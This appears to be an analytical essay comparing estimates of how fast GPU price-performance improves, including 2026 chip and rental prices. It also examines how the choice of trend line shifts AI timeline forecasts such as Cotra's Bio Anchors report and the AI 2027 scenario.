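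The evidence for a slowdown here is weaker than the two rates suggest. The GPU data show no slowing between 2011 and 2017, so either the slowdown came earlier or the difference between the rates reflects a change of measure. In the accompanying blog post, Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote that computing often looked cheaper than past trends would have predicted, perhaps because of bad conversions between metrics, but she still thought the slower rate was probably real. A constant conversion error would shift the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so her estimates of the rate are more reliable than her estimates of the level.

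In 2022 Epoch AI fitted a line to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used, it found a doubling time of 2.07 years, with a much wider interval of 1.54 to 3.13. Epoch AI preferred a figure of about 2.5 years even for AI, because it suspected that researchers had been moving to better GPUs over the years, which would make the chips they used improve faster than chips in general.

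Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, reanalysed the same 470 GPUs with a trend line that can bend in 2015. Price-performance doubled every 2.1 years before the bend and every 3.7 years after it. Epoch AI's figure of 2.46 years, fitted to the whole series, therefore averages a faster period and a slower one. Coyle and Hampton give their rates as 14.2 and 8.1 "% per year", which is easy to misread because these are changes in base-10 logarithms. The cost of a given speed fell about 28 percent a year before 2015 and 17 percent a year afterwards.

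The bend in 2015 is about 2.7 standard errors from zero. Coyle and Hampton chose that year mainly to space their periods evenly, not by searching for the sharpest bend, so the slowdown is statistically significant by roughly the ordinary threshold. But the doubling time after 2015 is uncertain, with an interval of 2.7 to 6 years. Ordinary processors slowed far more. The average of four benchmarks implies that their performance doubled every 1.5 years in 2000–2005, every 3.4 years in 2005–2015 and every 21 years after 2015.

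In Epoch AI's newest estimate, by contrast, performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them, so popular chips count for more.

That figure comes from fitting one trend to a series whose growth rate changed sharply. Growth was 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100 percent a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over ten years, the first rate gives less than a twofold gain and the second about a thousandfold. Even the average depends on the method. The measure rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² between the first quarter and the last, which is only 40 percent a year.

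### Why the lines differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the years covered. The AI Impacts line covers the 1990s and early 2000s, when ordinary processors were improving very fast. AI Impacts also reports a 75-year trend of tenfold growth every eight years, or a doubling every 2.4 years, which nearly matches Epoch AI's rate for 2006 to 2021. The quarter-century of fast growth looks like an exception to the longer trend.

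Number format matters almost as much. Epoch AI's 2022 study cites Bergal's 2019 estimates that GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic, every 3.0 years in 16-bit, and every 1.8 years in 16-bit with an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. Over ten years, the slowest rate gives a 5-fold gain and the fastest a 47-fold gain. Epoch AI distrusted the 1.8-year estimate because it rested on nine data points, and found little difference between formats in its own data.

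Del Sozzo and colleagues' headline figures for Nvidia's data-centre chips imply that price-performance doubles every 2.0 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 2.5 years in 32-bit. These figures follow from doubling times of 1.43 years for 16-bit speed, 1.67 years for 32-bit speed and 5.03 years for price. The 32-bit result is close to Epoch AI's 2.46 years, but the 16-bit result is more relevant to AI training, most of which no longer uses 32-bit arithmetic.

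Part of the gain from shorter number formats is a one-time benefit, because a designer who has gone from 16 bits to 4 has few bits left to remove. Del Sozzo and colleagues make this objection to "Huang's law", Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. The claim mixes formats from 16 bits down to 4. Epoch AI's newest measure avoids the problem by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic gets the same score for both.

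The choice of chips also changes the slope, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Epoch AI found in 2022 that performance per dollar doubled only every 2.95 years among the GPUs that ranked highest on that measure each month, slower than among GPUs as a whole. For speed alone, Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports growth of 36 percent a year in 16-bit arithmetic, while Del Sozzo and colleagues report 62 percent for Nvidia's data-centre chips. They attribute such gaps to datasets that give weight to seldom-used hardware, and to treating the special circuits for matrix arithmetic as a separate category from the rest of the chip.

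Finally, the sources measure price differently. AI Impacts used launch prices for one dataset and the prices on the archived page for the other. Epoch AI's newest series uses estimates of what buyers paid, except for Google's and Amazon's in-house chips, which it counts at procurement cost, without the margin an outside customer would pay. This makes those chips look like better value, although most of the spending is on Nvidia chips.

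One of Epoch AI's comparisons allows a rough back-test of the trend lines. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is roughly 200 times as fast as the P100 and costs about 5.5 times the P100's 2016 launch price after inflation, so it gives about 37 times the performance per dollar. Extrapolating the fast AI Impacts line over those nine years would have given a 180-fold gain, compared with 20-fold for Epoch AI's machine-learning line, 13-fold for its all-GPU line, and 5-fold for Coyle and Hampton's slower rate.

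Both the earlier line and the line refitted after 2015 missed badly, in opposite directions. The comparison uses only two chips and a measure that includes the contribution of the newer chip's matrix circuits, so it isn't enough to determine which of the middle lines is best. But it suggests that anyone who refitted in 2022 and planned on a doubling every 3.7 years would have been too pessimistic about AI hardware.

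### Prices in 2026

Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, and prices have risen sharply since. Fortune (2026) reported in August that some of Nvidia's largest customers would in many cases pay over 15 percent more for servers shipped from early 2027, because memory had become so expensive. Tom's Hardware reported prices of up to $8.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, but warned that such figures are very uncertain because Nvidia has never confirmed list prices. Nesov put a Blackwell rack at about $4 million with its surroundings. If both figures are right, a Rubin rack has to be more than twice as fast to match a Blackwell rack's price-performance.

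Rental prices show that older chips are in short supply. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier. If rents followed price-performance growing 1.4x a year, the rent on a given chip would fall by nearly 30 percent a year.

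GPU rents kept rising through the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing that the rent on an H200 had more than doubled since January. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand GPU prices by 17 to 21 percent on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

Posted prices are a weaker guide because the mix of chips on offer keeps changing. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı finds that the median hourly price for the newest generation rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Some of that rise must come from faster chips joining the group. The median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for older chips fell.

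A forecaster can convert a price rise into lost time. At a growth factor of 1.4 a year, a 15 percent rise cancels about five months of progress, the 38 percent rise in H100 contract prices cancels nearly a year, and a doubling of price cancels about two years. As with the TOP500, the forecaster has to decide whether progress will make up the lost time, in this case when memory gets cheaper again.

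A fixed trend line assumes a return to the earlier trend. That assumption is better supported for rents than for the TOP500, because the cause is known and rents include a large scarcity premium. But SemiAnalysis reports that only six months earlier, market observers were assuming rents would fall steeply, which is a good reason to distrust any line fitted to a few months of rental prices.

### Ten years on each line

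The table extends each line at a constant rate. The last column shows the time until a given amount of computing power costs a thousandth of what it does now.

| Price-performance line | Doubling time | Gain in ten years | Time to 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 25 years to 2017 | 1.2 years | 316-fold | 12 years |
| Epoch AI, chips sold 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 54-fold | 17 years |
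| Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs | 2.07 years | 28-fold | 20.6 years |
| Epoch AI, all 470 GPUs | 2.46 years | 17-fold | 24.5 years |
| AI Impacts, recent GPUs in 2017 | 3.6 years | 7-fold | 36 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, after 2015 | 3.7 years | 6.5-fold | 37 years |

The cluster in Nesov's example cost about $4.5 billion. Ten years later, hardware of the same speed would cost about $14 million on the top line, $160 million on the machine-learning line, $270 million on the line for all 470 GPUs and $690 million on the bottom line. A single university might be able to afford the lowest of these prices, but only governments and large companies could afford the highest.

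The two middle Epoch AI lines are much closer together than the extremes, but they still differ by a factor of 1.7 after ten years and reach a thousandfold fall four years apart. Since both come from the same study, the gap reflects only the selection of chips. The uncertainty within a single estimate can be larger. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for its newest growth rate is 36 to 66 percent a year, which compounds to a gain of between 22-fold and 160-fold over ten years.

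For AI training, a growth factor of about 1.4 looks like the best central estimate. Epoch AI's estimate for machine-learning GPUs, the 16-bit figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues, and the end-to-end growth in Epoch AI's newest series are all close to it. These estimates cover some of the same chips, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent results would be.

### The lines in well-known AI forecasts

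An influential 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it might take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when someone could afford that much. It based the computation estimates on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Cotra assumed that price-performance would double about every 2.5 years. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, she explained that this was slower than Moore's law but faster than the doubling every three to four years she saw between about 2008 and 2018.

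Cotra chose a rate between the earlier line and a refitted one. Two years later, Epoch AI measured a doubling time of 2.46 years, and AI chips have since improved a little faster than she assumed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective published in 2026, concludes that she was close on both spending and price-performance. Her headline date, in the 2050s, now looks far too late because she underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed that better algorithms would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and the retrospective puts the real factor at 3. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040.

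Changing the price-performance line moves the forecast less than correcting the overall growth rate does. According to the retrospective, forecasts like Cotra's projected that "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. At that rate, covering the roughly twelve orders of magnitude between the models of 2020 and her targets takes 21.5 years. Replacing her price-performance line with the AI Impacts long-run line shortens this to 17.5 years, and using Coyle and Hampton's slower rate lengthens it to 23. With the annual growth factor of 10.7 that the retrospective takes from later data, it takes less than 12.

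So the price-performance line did not cause the forecast to fail. But the sketch understates the line's importance, because 21.5 years from 2020 is about 2042, well before Cotra's median. Her forecast must have allowed growth to slow in later decades, and the price-performance line matters more when the other terms grow more slowly.

Critics pointed out some of this at the time. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that it used a single fixed rate of price decline when it should have used a range that changes over time. Hobbhahn's objection holds up better, and it applies to every row of the table above.

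Epoch AI also projected GPU speed from physical limits, using a model fitted to nearly 2,000 GPUs. Almost all past gains in speed came from smaller transistors and more cores, so the model extends both trends until transistors are roughly the size of a silicon atom. On that assumption, progress stops between 2027 and 2035, with chips at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ flop/s in 32-bit arithmetic. The researchers had wanted to forecast speed per dollar but found prices too hard to predict.

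If price-performance stopped improving when speed did, growth of 1.4 times a year would yield only a 1.4-fold gain from 2026 if progress ended in 2027, or about 20-fold if it lasted until 2035. In either case, the cost of computing on this kind of chip would never fall a thousandfold. However, chips could still get cheaper, and the speed ceiling covers only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. By Nesov's figures, a Blackwell package already does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, using specialised circuits and two pieces of silicon.

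The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used physical quantities instead of dollars in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. It assumed that chips would improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and that the number produced would grow by a factor of 1.65, so the world's AI computing power would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year. A commenter replying to Nesov used the same two factors and added a third, 1.5, for the rising share of chips used in the largest training run, so that run's computing power would grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

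Changing the chip trend line in a forecast like this has little effect. Replacing an annual growth factor of 1.35 with Coyle and Hampton's 1.21 reduces compute after three years by a factor of 1.4, which is about three months of growth when total compute grows by a factor of 3.4 a year. With the AI Impacts long-run rate, compute reaches the same level eight months earlier. In 2026, members of the project gave median dates for the full automation of coding that ranged from 2029 to the early 2030s. With later dates, more of the forecast falls in years when spending may be growing more slowly.

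### If spending levels off

Fast-growing spending makes a hardware error look small when measured in years, because compute takes less time to grow by the same ratio. If training compute grows by a factor of 3.55 a year, a forecast that overestimates it by a factor of 4 is about a year early. If only price-performance is growing, by a factor of 1.4 a year, the same overestimate makes the forecast about four years early.

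Spending on AI was still rising steeply in late 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic past $600 billion a quarter. Epoch AI notes that the whole industry's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up the overall buildout would require dramatic economic changes.

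A single developer's computing power can still grow faster than the industry's, but only while its share of the chips is rising. That share has room to rise because most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories' frontier models.

Nesov estimated in 2025 that if the pace of 2024 to 2026 continued, a leading training cluster would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought the first figure borderline plausible and the second impossible unless AI had passed important capability thresholds by then. He calculated that without further growth in spending, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take about 22 years, until 2050.

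His estimate of 22 years depends almost entirely on the growth factor of 1.4. The table shows how long a further 2,000-fold increase would take on other trend lines if spending keeps growing by a factor of 2.35 a year and if it stays flat.

| Price-performance line | Growth factor | Spending still growing | Spending flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 25 years to 2017 | 1.78 | 5.3 years | 13 years |
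| Epoch AI, chips sold 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 6.1 years | 19 years |
| Nesov's assumption | 1.40 | 6.4 years | 23 years |
| Epoch AI, all 470 GPUs | 1.33 | 6.7 years | 27 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, after 2015 | 1.21 | 7.3 years | 41 years |

The fastest and slowest lines give dates two years apart while spending grows, but nearly three decades apart once it stops. The column for growing spending is only illustrative, because even the shortest of its periods would end with a cluster costing more than $10 trillion.

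Chip sales suggest that growth in AI compute is already coming less from spending and more from price-performance. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, spending on AI chips rose 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, while price-performance rose 2.5-fold. But in the last year of that period, spending rose only about 1.6-fold and price-performance rose 1.8-fold. One year is weak evidence of a trend, and Blackwell's arrival made this one unusually good for price-performance, but it shows that price-performance can contribute more than spending even during a boom.

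Several commenters thought Nesov's slowdown too severe. One argued that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink once demand stopped growing, which could cut the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60 percent. Nesov replied that even a cut of about 60 percent would happen only once and would shorten the 22 years by 2.8. The commenter with the physical factors expected chip production to keep growing by a factor of about 1.3 a year and chips to improve by a factor of 1.2, which together give 1.56 a year. At that rate the 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years. The two disagree about production, but even the commenter's estimate has compute growing two or three times more slowly than it does today.

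Construction could slow growth in AI compute even if funding continues. Epoch AI points out that data centres drawing more than a gigawatt typically take several years to build, and that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. If construction were the limit, an error in the price-performance line would matter less for a while, because companies could not turn cheaper chips into larger clusters until they had data centres to house them.

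Treating spending and price-performance as separate is a simplification. In 2026, rapidly growing demand raised prices, so each extra dollar bought less computing power than a trend line would predict. A plateau in spending would probably reverse that at first, as scarcity premiums and margins fell. Over a longer period, it could slow the growth of price-performance, because chip makers pay for research out of sales and, under Wright's law, costs fall more slowly once production stops growing exponentially. If the annual growth factor fell from 1.4 to 1.2, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 42 years instead of 23.
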